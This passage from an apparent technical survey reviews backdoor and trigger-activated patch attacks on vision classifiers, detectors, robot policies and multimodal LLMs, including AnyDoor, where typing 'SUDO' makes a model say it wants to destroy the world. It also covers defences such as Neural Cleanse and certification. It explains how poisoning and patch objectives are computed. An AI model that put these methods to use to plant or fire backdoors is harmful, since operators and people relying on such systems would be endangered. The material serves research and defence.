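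Attacks with real objects have also needed varied training photos. *BadDet+* (2026) cites 2024 work by Doan and colleagues in which detector backdoors with synthetic triggers transferred poorly to physical traffic signs. Adding pictures of real triggers to the training set helped. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), researchers who used a T-shirt as a trigger poisoned the training set with many real photos, and added more from situations where the attack had worked poorly.

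Wang and colleagues got their generated triggers to work on a detector. In 100 photos with a real lemon or beach ball, the detector missed 97% to 99% of the objects. Making the detector label every object an aeroplane worked less often, for 70% to 80% of objects. The attacker had poisoned 10% to 20% of the training images.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *BadVLA* (2025) used a red mug and a red stick as triggers and reports success rates of up to 98.3% for the stick. Its main tests show that the model can learn an object as a trigger, but they ran on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and used no real camera.

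*FlowHijack* (2026) links the trigger to an object's condition, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, and includes demonstrations on a real Franka robot arm. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) also uses a real robot, but to test a defence. The researchers placed a trigger object at random positions in view of a two-armed robot's camera. They collected 1,600 demonstrations of four tasks, such as grasping a can, and used a poisoning rate of 30%.

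A paper can include photographs of a robot without having physically tested the backdoor. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), the trigger combines the arm's starting pose with words in the instruction. The researchers scripted the intended behaviour on a real arm without running a poisoned model, and left measuring the physical attack to future work.

### How much poison the attack needs

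The shares of poisoned data in these experiments range from under 0.3% to 40%, but even a high share can mean few photos when the training set is small. Wenger and colleagues trained on about 428 clean photos, so a 25% share for one trigger was about 143 poisoned photos, which one person could take in an afternoon. In Wang and colleagues' tests on face verification, where the model decides whether two photos show the same person, a share of only 1% meant about 5,000 pictures in a collection of 500,000. Real glasses then activated the backdoor 80.5% of the time, and real bandanas 91.6%.

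These figures don't show how many photos an attacker would need against a large commercial system. Adding clean data may dilute the effect of the poisoned photos, and the developer may retrain more of the network than the researchers did. The experiment with 10 of 75 people under the attacker's control is closer to a larger system, but 75 people is still a small group.

The test photos also cover a narrow range of people and conditions. Both face studies recruited 10 volunteers, and the photos in the study by Wenger and colleagues are mostly well lit and taken from straight ahead. The same people wore the trigger in the training and test photos. High success rates in such tests are good evidence that the trigger will work in a new photo of a person and object from the training data, but weaker evidence that it will work for a stranger wearing similar sunglasses or with a camera high on a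 wall.

### Triggers that fire by accident

Making a trigger easier to recognise also makes accidental errors more likely. In the linear example with nine weighted corner pixels, a speck of glare brighter than a third of full white lowers the score below zero if it falls on any of them. Errors that occur without the attacker's involvement may cause harm, but they also give the operator a chance to discover the backdoor.

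This risk is greatest when the backdoor works for everyone. Sunglasses had a 100% success rate in Wenger and colleagues' tests, so the model identified any volunteer who wore them as the target person. If such a model controlled an office door, staff would discover this as soon as people arrived wearing sunglasses. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* excludes human features such as hands and eyes as triggers because of this risk, but it keeps jeans and chairs, which would also appear very often.

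Dao and colleagues designed their attack to work for only one person and measured accidental activation on 8,104 of their photos. The model misidentified other people wearing the attacker's sunglasses as the target in 13.9% of cases, and people wearing the fake beard in 12.5%. Adding a term to the attacker's objective that rewards correct labels for everyone else lowered these rates to 2.5% and 3.9% without making the attack less successful.

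The extra term barely changed how often similar-looking objects activated the backdoor. When the intended person wore an accessory resembling the fake beard, the backdoor activated 50.8% of the time without the term and 49.7% with it. For accessories resembling the sunglasses, the rates were only 0.7% and 0.9%. Such low rates help an attacker avoid accidental activations, but they also mean that a replacement pair might not work.

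Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors suggest that accidental errors can occur even without poisoning. In the earlier study by Dao and colleagues, a model with no trigger photos in its training data gave the target label to 26.2% of one volunteer's photos with sunglasses. The researchers suspect that the target's ordinary eyeglasses looked similar to the sunglasses. An attack success rate measured on that volunteer and target would overstate the effect of the poisoning.

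## Attacks that leave the model unchanged and still wait for a chosen trigger

A backdoor attacker must change the model before it will respond to a trigger such as sunglasses or a flower. PatchBackdoor gets a similar response without changing the model, by fixing a printed pattern, called a backdoor patch, in the camera's view. Related attacks use other triggers, including a sound, a coloured light and a word typed into a chat.

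### Giving a model a new task

Researchers already knew that a fixed pattern can change how a model processes the rest of a picture. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) gave classifiers trained on ImageNet a small picture surrounded by a computed frame. One frame made a classifier count white squares, and another made it read handwritten digits. The attacker translates the classifier's labels using a list made in advance, in which "white shark", for example, means three squares.

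Six networks counted the squares correctly at least 97.6% of the time. They classified 95% to 97.5% of new digits correctly, but only 59% to 69% of new CIFAR-10 images. A digit was 28 pixels wide in an input 299 pixels wide, so the frame covered about 99% of the input.

Yuan and colleagues call reprogramming the closest earlier work to their own, but doubt that its large digital patterns would work in the physical world. Their attack requires less of the pattern than reprogramming does, because the pattern only has to let the model perform its normal task until the trigger appears.

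### Computing a backdoor patch

The attacker, who can read the model's weights but not its training data, chooses a trigger and collects ordinary pictures of the kind the camera takes. Software then makes two versions of each picture, one with the patch alone and one with both the patch and the trigger. The patch starts as random pixels, which the attacker adjusts until the model produces its normal output for the first version and the output the attacker chose for the second.

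With p for the patch and t for the trigger, the attacker chooses the pixels of p to solve this problem:

- Minimize α · (the sum of ℓ(F(x ⊕ p; θ), y)) + (1 − α) · (the sum of ℓ(F(x ⊕ p ⊕ t; θ), y*)).

Poisoned training has a similar pair of goals, but in this attack the attacker changes only p, not θ. α sets how much normal behaviour matters relative to the attack, and 0.5 usually works. On small images the two losses can change at very different speeds, so the attacker may have to adjust α during the search.

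The attacker often doesn't have correct labels for the collected pictures, so Yuan and colleagues replace y with the model's own answer to each picture without the patch. They borrow this idea from distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. Here the model with the patch imitates the model without it, including its mistakes.

The attacker also has to allow for how the printer and camera change the patch's appearance. Expectation over transformation averages over many random views, but when a surface stays fixed in the camera's view, the attacker can measure that view directly. The attacker prints a calibration board with blocks of known colours and square markers that software can recognise, puts it where the patch will go and takes a few photos. The markers divide the board into small pieces, and software works out how each piece is stretched in the photo, so the method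 also works on surfaces that aren't flat, such as a car bonnet. A single-layer neural network learns how the colours change when printed and photographed.

Both corrections are differentiable, so the attacker can apply them during the search and backpropagate the loss to the pixels of the image file that will be printed. Yuan and colleagues model at least two conditions, the normal scene and the scene with the trigger. Modelling both matters most when the trigger is a change in lighting, because the new lighting also changes how the patch looks.

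### One scale for both kinds of patch

If α is 0, the search no longer penalizes a patch that causes errors without the trigger. Yuan and colleagues point out that the attacker can then train a standard adversarial patch, though matching the objective of Brown and colleagues exactly would also require leaving the trigger out of the training pictures. If α is 1, the search optimizes only for normal behaviour, and the patch is harmless. The attacker can therefore move between adversarial patches and backdoor patches by changing α.

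The value of α is a poor guide to how a finished patch behaves, because many values could produce a patch that meets both goals well. Comparing the error rates with and without the trigger is more useful. An ordinary patch causes errors at about the same rate either way, while an ideal backdoor patch adds no errors until the trigger appears. In the least favourable of Yuan and colleagues' main results, the model misclassified 6% of images without the patch, 21% with the patch alone and 93% with the patch and the trigger. That patch behaves much more like a backdoor than an ordinary patch, but it still causes many errors without the trigger.

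### Results on image files

In most tests the patch was a strip along the top and left edges of the image, with the original picture shrunk to fit the remaining space. The trigger was a white square next to the strip. Yuan and colleagues used the image sets CIFAR-10, Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) and Caltech101 (about a hundred kinds of object). The table compares PatchBackdoor with the attack from *BadNets*, which here poisoned 10% of the training images.

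| Images | Network | Original accuracy | PatchBackdoor: clean accuracy | PatchBackdoor: attack success | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 95.9% | 89.1% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 94.3% | 84.0% | 95.5% | 91.0% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 93.7% | 79.0% | 93.1% | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| Imagenette | MobileNet-V2 | 96.1% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
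| Imagenette | ResNet50 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 98.3% | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| Imagenette | VGG16 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Caltech101 | MobileNet-V2 | 89.3% | 85.1% | 97.6% | 88.8% | 89.5% |
| Caltech101 | ResNet50 | 92.2% | 88.8% | 98.0% | 90.8% | 88.9% |
| Caltech101 | VGG16 | 91.0% | 80.5% | 93.3% | 76.4% | 89.4% |

The attack succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by 10 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, by at most 7 on Imagenette and by 3 to 10 on Caltech101. Yuan and colleagues think CIFAR-10 lost the most because its small images leave fewer pixels for the patch. Shrinking the picture may also have contributed. The strip was 7 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image and covered about 39% of its area. A test with a plain grey strip would have shown how much accuracy the model loses from shrinking alone.

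On Imagenette, widening the strip at first improved both clean accuracy and attack success. Beyond about 40 pixels, attack success kept rising but clean accuracy fell, because too little of the picture remained.

PatchBackdoor did better than *BadNets* on the larger images and about as well on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. However, the poisoning attack performed unusually badly in this comparison. The small fixed triggers that Li, Zhai and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* on ImageNet, succeeded at least 99% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor patch can outperform a well-made backdoor. (Yuan and colleagues also tried a lower poisoning rate, which they give as 1% in the text and 5% in the table.)

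A larger trigger raised the model's accuracy on images that didn't contain it. Yuan and colleagues explain that a larger trigger makes the attack easier, so the search can use more of the patch to preserve the model's normal answers. The attack weakened as the trigger moved away from the patch. Changing the brightness of the whole image also worked as a trigger, though slightly less well than the square.

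### When the attacker has the wrong model

A developer may update the model without knowing that there is a patch in front of the camera. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a patch still works after such an update by pruning a network, which means removing its least important weights and retraining the rest. A patch computed for the original network succeeded 98.0% of the time on that network, 99.3% after 30% of the weights were removed, 95.8% after 60% and 11.4% after 90%. A patch computed for the original and the most heavily pruned network together succeeded at least 94.6% of the time on each of the four versions.

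The failures also suggest that Yuan and colleagues may have measured success differently from how they defined it. Their definition counts every misclassified image, so a failed attack on a model with 98% accuracy should score well below 10%, unless the white square itself causes errors. Yet most of the patches that failed on another version scored 10% to 13%. Counting every image that receives the target label would give about 10% even if the attack did nothing, because Imagenette has ten classes and about one image in ten already belongs to the target class. If they did count target labels, their success rates are better evidence than the definition suggests.

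Another 40 rounds of training barely affected the attack, which succeeded 99.1% of the time before and 99.5% after. This was a mild test, though, because the extra training raised the model's accuracy only from 99.34% to 99.52%. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on different data could make the patch less effective. An attacker who can read the new model can quickly make a replacement. In one test, making a patch took five minutes on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and the result had 94.0% attack success and 92.7% clean accuracy.

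An attacker who can't read the weights can train a substitute model to imitate the victim's outputs. A patch computed on such a substitute succeeded against the victim 98.3% of the time, with 92.2% clean accuracy. The attacker in this test knew the victim's architecture and had images similar to its training data, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who has to guess the architecture.

Yuan and colleagues also ran four detectors that look for images unlike the training data. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random patched image as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors scored 68% to 78% on CIFAR-10 images with the patch, compared with 90% to 99.5% on photographs of house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR-10. A single patched image is therefore hard to pick out, but the patch is in every frame, so an operator has many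 chances to notice a small but constant difference.

### A toy car beside a traffic sign

The only physical test used a traffic-sign classifier that Yuan and colleagues trained on their own photos, taken from different angles. They printed the patch on A4 paper, placed it below the signs and used a model car as the trigger. Clean accuracy was 90.73%, and the classifier misclassified the sign every time the car was present.

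The result shows that the attack can work through a real camera, but not how reliably. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many photos they took or how accurate the classifier was without the patch. They also give no error rate for the car without the patch, so the car alone may have caused some of the errors. They trained the classifier themselves, so the test is weak evidence about how the attack would work on a commercial sign reader trained on many more photos.

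### Sound as a trigger

The attack in *TPatch* uses ultrasound to trigger an adversarial patch. Many cameras use motion sensors to detect shaking and compensate for it. Sound at a sensor's resonant frequency makes it register motion that isn't there, and the camera's correction blurs the picture. The attacker measures which blurs the equipment can produce, chooses one, and computes a patch that causes an error only under a blur of about the same strength and direction.

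As in PatchBackdoor, the search balances a loss on triggered pictures against a loss on untriggered ones. It also averages over many positions and views, so the patch doesn't need a fixed place in the frame and can stand at the roadside. The attacker needs a recognition model similar to the victim's, the same type of camera for measurements, and a sound source close to the victim's camera.

In simulation, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the patch worked with the blur and had no effect without it. The patch hid an object from a detector 88.4% of the time, made a detector report an object that wasn't there 91.9% of the time, and changed a classifier's label 85.7% of the time. Success depended heavily on the target label. Against one classifier, the success rate was over 99% for "traffic light" and 0.04% for "trolleybus".

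For the road tests, a small autonomous vehicle drove towards the patch at 5 km/h with a phone as its camera. The researchers reported the best run of 150 consecutive frames, about five seconds of video, so their rates are higher than an average over the whole approach would be. With a patch computed for the detector under test, a real stop sign went undetected in every frame and a false one appeared in 86.4%. In a control without a patch, similar blur hid a stop sign in only 3.3% of frames, so the attack needs both the patch and the sound.

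The attack has a short range. With a 30-centimetre loudspeaker array by the road, it hid the sign in all of the best 50 frames at 6 metres, but in only 70% at 7 metres. False signs were harder to produce, and the success rate fell from 98% at 5 metres to 48% at 7. The researchers tested speeds up to 15 km/h and ran the detectors on recorded video, so they didn't measure how a car would react. Ordinary driving activated the patch by accident at average rates of about 1% across the speeds tested.

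### Coloured light and traffic cones

In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that the sound attack needs expensive equipment close to the target and detailed knowledge of its camera. Their attacker instead shines a coloured torch on the patch or puts an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, beside it. One patch can also produce several errors. For example, the detector might miss a stop sign under one colour of light and mistake it for a traffic light under another.

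On image files, the coloured-light attack succeeded 72% to 86% of the time against three detectors. An attempt counted as a success only if the detector read the sign normally without the light and made the intended error under each colour. In outdoor tests with real light, the success rate fell to between 37% and 49%. Hiding the sign still worked at least 96% of the time, but producing the chosen wrong label worked only 59% to 69% of the time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because the real light differed from the simulated colours and they had limited control over its brightness. They add that the attack is weaker in daylight, which washes out the coloured light.

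A separate object works as a trigger only when it is close to the target. With a traffic cone less than 5 centimetres from the stop sign, the YOLOv5 detector missed the sign 95.5% of the time. At 15 to 20 centimetres the rate was 51.5%, and beyond 30 centimetres the cone had almost no effect. Since most stop signs stand on tall poles, an attacker would have trouble putting a cone that close without attracting attention. The attack's success rate also fell with distance from the camera, from 95.1% at 2 to 4 metres to 50.5% at 8 to 10 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds.

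Each extra error also makes a suitable patch harder to find, because the same pixels have to satisfy another condition. On image files, the cone-type trigger turned a harmless patch into one that hid the sign 70% to 88% of the time. When the patch had to cause one error without the trigger and a different one with it, it succeeded 42% to 55% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues say that the attack also works on models the attacker knows nothing about. Their tests on depth estimation, where a model estimates how far away objects are, give little support for this. Patches succeeded 56% to 85% of the time on the model used to compute them, but at most 18.5% of the time on any other model.

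### A word that activates an image

AnyDoor attacks models that answer written questions about pictures. In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compute one pattern that works on any image but takes effect only when the question contains a chosen word. In their main example, the word "SUDO" makes the model reply that it wants to destroy the world. Questions without the chosen word should get the same answers as before.

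The search again uses two losses, with the model's answers to unaltered images as the correct answers. The attacker needs the model's gradients and a few dozen images paired with questions. The pattern can be a bounded perturbation of the whole image, a patch in each corner or a narrow border. Only the bounded perturbation is a universal perturbation in the strict sense.

Against LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, a six-pixel border computed from 40 examples produced the exact sentence 89.5% to 95.5% of the time on three sets of images. A whole-image perturbation of up to 32 out of 255 did so only 52.5% to 72.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues also randomly paired ten other trigger phrases with ten other replies, and these pairs worked 65.1% of the time on average. The attacker can choose the trigger, but some choices work better than others. The trigger may also be less specific than the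 attacker wants, since "sudo" in lower case activated the pattern 59.5% of the time.

It is less clear that the model behaves normally without the trigger. Lu and colleagues compared its answers with the originals using BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words and gives 100 for identical text. Under the border attack, the answers scored between 41 and 47, so they had changed, though they may still have been correct.

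Lu and colleagues suggest sticking the pattern on a robot's camera, but only as a concept, so the evidence for AnyDoor comes from image files. As with lens stickers, the camera would probably blur the fine detail, and an attacker would have to redesign the pattern. The trigger itself, however, is easy to deliver because anyone can type a word.

### Why the trigger needs a non-linear model

In the linear stop-sign model, the effects of the patch and the trigger add up as long as the two don't overlap. Elsayed and colleagues make the same point about reprogramming a linear model, where a fixed pattern can shift every output towards one label but can't change how the model processes the rest of the image.

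This severely limits the attacker. Suppose clean stop signs score from 0.7 to 1.3. The patch alone must lower the score by less than 0.7, or the model will misread some signs without the trigger. The patch and trigger together must lower it by more than 1.3, or the model will still recognise some signs when the trigger appears. The trigger must therefore contribute more than 0.6, the spread of the clean scores. A plain grey sticker contributes only 0.2, so no patch can make it a reliable trigger.

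A neuron in a deep network can respond to a combination of a patch and a trigger. A common kind of neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. If the input starts at −1 and the patch and the trigger each add 1, the neuron outputs a positive value only when both are present.

| In the picture | Input to the neuron | Output | Change in the stop sign's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 0 |
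| Patch only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The last column assumes the neuron feeds into the score with a weight of −3. The attacker can't add such a neuron but can search for a patch that makes existing neurons work roughly like this.

Jiang and colleagues prove that in any non-linear model trained by gradients, some pixels outside an object change how pixels within it affect the output. They do not prove that this interaction is large enough to exploit.

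Their next result gives a condition for an attack. Let g₀ be the gradient of the loss on the correct label without the trigger, and g₁ the gradient with it. If g₀ and g₁ are at least 90° apart and g₁ is large enough, a small change to the patch in the direction g₁ − g₀ causes an error with the trigger but not without it. In the linear stop-sign model, the two gradients always point the same way, so the condition fails. For a deep network the condition is stricter than necessary. Unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, the attacker can find a small change that raises one loss without raising the other.

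The model has to be non-linear only when the trigger is separate from the patch, like the toy car, the traffic cone or the typed word. Other triggers alter the patch itself. Blur mixes the patch's pixels, and coloured light changes how bright they look. A green pattern is dark under red light and bright under green, so even a linear model could respond to it under only one of the two lights.

### A backdoor, a conditional patch or a new model

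Yuan and colleagues call their attack a backdoor because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Lu and colleagues justify using the label for AnyDoor by its timing. An ordinary adversarial image takes effect as soon as the model receives it, whereas a backdoor attacker prepares the harmful behaviour first and activates it later. AnyDoor also separates these steps, although both happen while the model is in use.

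Timing alone doesn't distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial patch. *TPatch* describes an attack that also separates preparation from activation, but calls it an adversarial patch. Jiang and colleagues use the same term for their attack. Removing such a patch ends the effect, and copies of the model behind other cameras are never affected.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an adversarial patch made of transparent fluorescent ink, which becomes visible on a traffic sign when the attacker switches on an ultraviolet lamp. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink and a lamp as the trigger for a backdoor attack. A passer-by might see much the same thing in both cases, but the attackers have different access to the model. The patch attacker must find an ink pattern that fools an existing model, while the backdoor attacker can make the ink look like ordinary graffiti.

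There is also a case for saying that a fixed patch does modify the model. Yuan and colleagues themselves treat f(x ⊕ p) as a new model whose parameters are the patch's pixels. The first layer of the network shows that this is more than a figure of speech. A neuron there multiplies pixels by weights and adds a constant b. Separating the patch from the rest of the picture gives

w_x·x + (w_p·p + b)

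where w_x and w_p are the weights on the picture and on the patch. Since the patch never changes, everything in the brackets is a constant. A network that always sees the patch therefore gives the same answers as a network without a patch but with different constants in its first layer. Elsayed and colleagues note the same equivalence for their frames.

The equivalence is exact in an image file and approximate through a camera, because lighting slightly changes how the patch appears. A patch gives the attacker much less control than editing the model file, which allows changes to any weight in any layer. The patch affects only first-layer constants, and only for neurons that receive its pixels. In most image networks, each early neuron receives input from a small neighbourhood, which may be one reason why PatchBackdoor worked better with the trigger close to the patch.

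*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) distinguishes transfer learning, which may change a model's parameters to suit a new task, from reprogramming, which has to work through the input. By that standard, PatchBackdoor is a conditional patch, and its "true" under "no model modification" is correct. Calling it a conditional patch is also more useful to someone looking for the cause, because inspecting the weights would find nothing. The word "backdoor" is still useful as a warning that a system can pass an ordinary accuracy test with the patch already in place.

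### The cost of three favourable marks

The attacks avoid write access in exchange for other requirements.

| Attack | What the attacker leaves in place | Trigger | What the attacker needs to know | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBackdoor | A patch on a surface always in view | A chosen object or change in lighting | The weights, or enough to train a substitute | One test with a toy car |
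| TPatch | A patch on a sign or by the road | Blur caused by ultrasound | A similar model and the type of camera | Slow drives on closed roads |
| SwitchPatch | A patch on the target object | Coloured light or a nearby object | The weights, or a similar model | Tests on a closed road |
| AnyDoor | A pattern over or around every image | A chosen word or phrase | The weights | None |

PatchBackdoor needs a surface that stays in the same part of the picture, so it isn't suited to a hand-held camera. The attacks on road signs don't need one, but their patches have to work from many distances, and the attacks succeed less often as the camera or the trigger moves away.

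The "true" under "arbitrary trigger" means that the attacker can choose the trigger, such as a toy car, but the patch has to be whatever pattern the search produces for that car and that model. Yuan and colleagues tested a white square, a change in brightness and one toy car. These tests show that the trigger doesn't have to be a computed pattern, but not that any object would work. A backdoor attacker with write access, by contrast, can keep training the model until it recognises a difficult object.

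The patch also has to stay in view for as long as the attacker waits for the trigger. A printed strip that covers a third of the picture is much easier to find than a changed weight, and anyone who notices it can take it down.

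## Which defences cover which attacks

Some defences against backdoors, patches or perturbations do little against the other two kinds of attack. Others work against more than one kind, and a few work better against an attack they weren't designed for, which suggests that the attacks have something in common.

### Control of the data, code and weights

A backdoor attacker has to tamper with the training data, the code, the weights or the computer before the trigger will work, so a developer who controls all four can block the attack. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* notes, for instance, that an attacker can't easily poison training images that come from secure cameras.

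The paper's check on training code follows the same principle. Each training step produces a graph of the computations behind the loss. Malicious loss code has to run the model again on the doctored images, which adds branches to the graph. To detect these branches, an expert examines and signs the correct graph once, and the training program compares the graph from every step with it. Every step needs checking because a backdoor can succeed even if the malicious code runs in only some steps. The check assumes that the attacker can change the loss computation but not the signed graph.

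None of these controls hinders a patch or a perturbation. Goodfellow et al. and Brown et al. fooled unmodified models, as did Yuan et al. with a patch that takes effect only when triggered.

### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against perturbations, makes the attack part of the training:

- Minimize, over θ, the sum over all training images of the largest ℓ(F(x′; θ), y) for any x′ within ε of x.

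At each step of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model, usually with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The model learns to resist only the kinds of changes that these attacks make.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and ranks them by the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares 186 of the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones. The table gives the leading results from both sources. The CIFAR-10 figures come from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

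| Images | Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 out of 255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 out of 255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 out of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. The figures in the other two rows may be slightly too favourable, because both models use a technique called MeanSparse. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model that also uses it fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under another attack.

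The defence also lowers clean accuracy. Robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture, depending on the images and the limit. Bunzel had to use a similar architecture in about half of these comparisons. With exact matches only, the gap was 4.0 to 14.0 points. More computing power may not close the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024) predicts from scaling laws that the best methods of its time would level off at about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, however much computing power a developer used.

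A patch can change a pixel by the full 255, far outside these limits. To test whether adversarial training still helps, Tao and colleagues searched five robust ImageNet models for natural backdoors. When they limited the number of altered pixels, they still found triggers that worked more than 70% of the time on models trained against small changes. On the model trained against the largest changes, the trigger had to be so big that they did not count it as a natural backdoor. They conclude that adversarial training helps to some extent but considerably reduces accuracy.

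### Guarantees within a limit

AutoAttack tests a model against known attacks, while a certificate rules out every attack within a stated limit, including unknown ones. For example, in the linear stop-sign model, a perturbation of size ε lowers the score by at most 10ε, so no perturbation smaller than 0.1 can change the label of a sign that scores 1.0.

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the resulting range for every neuron in a deep network, layer by layer. The ranges widen as they pass through the network, so the guarantee becomes looser. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) used this method to certify 84.1% of handwritten digits but only about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 50%, and the method didn't scale to ImageNet. These results are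 six years old, so they illustrate the drawbacks of certification better than they indicate what is possible now.

According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, a certified model also resists any backdoor whose trigger counts as a small change. The certificate doesn't cover triggers that are real objects or features of the scene, such as a rare car colour. Raising the limit on the size of a change to cover them wouldn't work, because some small changes should alter the answer, such as a short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1, which can turn it into a 7.

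A model can therefore have both a certificate and a backdoor. In the backdoored linear model, the corner pixel has a weight of −3, so a perturbation of at most ε per pixel lowers the score by at most 13ε. With ε = 0.05, a sign that scores 1.0 can't fall below 0.35, so the certificate is valid. Fully lighting the corner pixel changes it by 1, 20 times the limit, and the score drops to −2.0. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, certified CIFAR-10 models gave the attacker's label every time a small sticker appeared.

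Patches need a different kind of guarantee. *Minority Reports Defense* and *PatchCleanser* cover different parts of the picture so that at least one covered version hides the whole patch. This doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or how the model got its weights, so in principle it should also work against a small backdoor trigger. The strip in PatchBackdoor is too large to cover, but covering the trigger next to it should also prevent the error.

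### Searching for a backdoor by computing a patch

In a backdoored model, a small change can give almost any image the attacker's label. To make the linear model classify the stop sign as a speed limit, a patch attacker has to blacken or whiten at least 17 pixels if the model is clean, but only one if it is backdoored. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test a trained model for a backdoor. The defender needs the model and some clean, correctly labelled images, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

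1. Choose one label and treat it as the attacker's possible target.
2. Compute the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to more than 99% of the clean images.
3. Repeat this for every label.
4. Look for a label whose patch is much smaller than the others.

With r for the patch's colours, m for its opacity at each pixel and y* for the label under test, step 2 solves this problem:

- Minimize the sum of ℓ(F(x ⊙ (1 − m) + r ⊙ m; θ), y*) over the clean images, plus λ times the sum of the entries in m.

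Without the second term, this is an ordinary targeted patch attack run by the defender. The second term shrinks the patch, and the software adjusts λ during the search to keep it effective.

In step 4, the defender finds the median patch size and then the median distance of the patch sizes from it. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its patch size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times that median distance. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. The defender flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

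Suppose the patches for seven labels cover 16, 52, 58, 61, 64, 68 and 73 pixels. The median is 61. The distances from it are 45, 9, 3, 0, 3, 7 and 12, and their median is 7. The smallest patch has an index of 45 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 4.3, so the rule flags its label. The largest patch has an index of 1.2.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on six backdoored models for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and the corresponding clean models were all below 2. The rule also wrongly flagged 23 labels in one backdoored face model with 1,283 labels, and one label in another. The full search on the 1,283-label model took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Dropping unpromising labels early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

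In the four models with a white square as the trigger, the search found a similar pattern in the same corner. In the other two, whose backdoors were planted with TrojanNN, the computed patch looked different from the trigger and appeared elsewhere in the image. One was about 311 pixels in size, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger. Both computed patches still worked at least 97.5% of the time. The search finds a pattern that the model responds to, which may not be the one the attacker planted.

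This is good evidence that patches and backdoors are related, and it explains two weaknesses of the test. A clean model may have an unusually small patch for one label by chance, and Tao and colleagues' natural backdoors suggest that this happens. The test also depends on the planted trigger being small. Wenger and colleagues found that it flagged none of their models with tattoo or bandana triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test.

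A model that passes isn't safe from ordinary patches, because the rule ignores working patches that are all of similar size.

### Adversarial-example detectors on backdoors

Some defences leave the model alone and look for suspicious images as they arrive. Jin and colleagues took four detectors designed for perturbations and tried them on backdoor triggers as well:

- Model mutation adds random noise to the weights and counts how often the image's label changes.
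- The activation method checks which label the image resembles at each layer and looks for sudden switches.
- Kernel density estimation measures how close the image's features are to those of normal images with the same label.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality compares the image's distances to its nearest neighbours among those normal images.

Guessing would score 50% in the table, as in Yuan and colleagues' detector tests. The first figure in each cell is for perturbations and the second is for backdoors.

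| Task and trigger | Model mutation | Activation method | Kernel density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 97.6% / 92.7% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 85.5% / 100.0% | 92.5% / 96.7% |
| Traffic signs, white square | 93.9% / 81.8% | 85.0% / 96.3% | 79.5% / 99.3% | 90.7% / 99.3% |
| Faces, square | 92.5% / 96.5% | 94.5% / 94.9% | 80.8% / 99.6% | 82.9% / 87.7% |
| Faces, watermark | 84.9% / 80.8% | 94.5% / 95.7% | 78.0% / 70.9% | 85.1% / 75.9% |

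In ten of the sixteen comparisons, the detector did better on backdoors than on the perturbations it was designed for. Both kinds of image start out resembling their true class inside the network but end up with the wrong label, so the network processes them differently from normal images with that label. The watermark was harder to detect because it spreads over the whole picture.

The model-mutation detector can cover both adversarial perturbations and backdoors, but it needs opposite tests for them. It adds noise to the model's weights and checks whether an image's label changes. A little noise changes the label of a perturbed image, which lies close to the decision boundary. A backdoored image keeps its label even when the noise is strong enough to change the labels of most normal images, so the detector worked on backdoors only after Jin and colleagues reversed the test to look for unusually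 stable labels.

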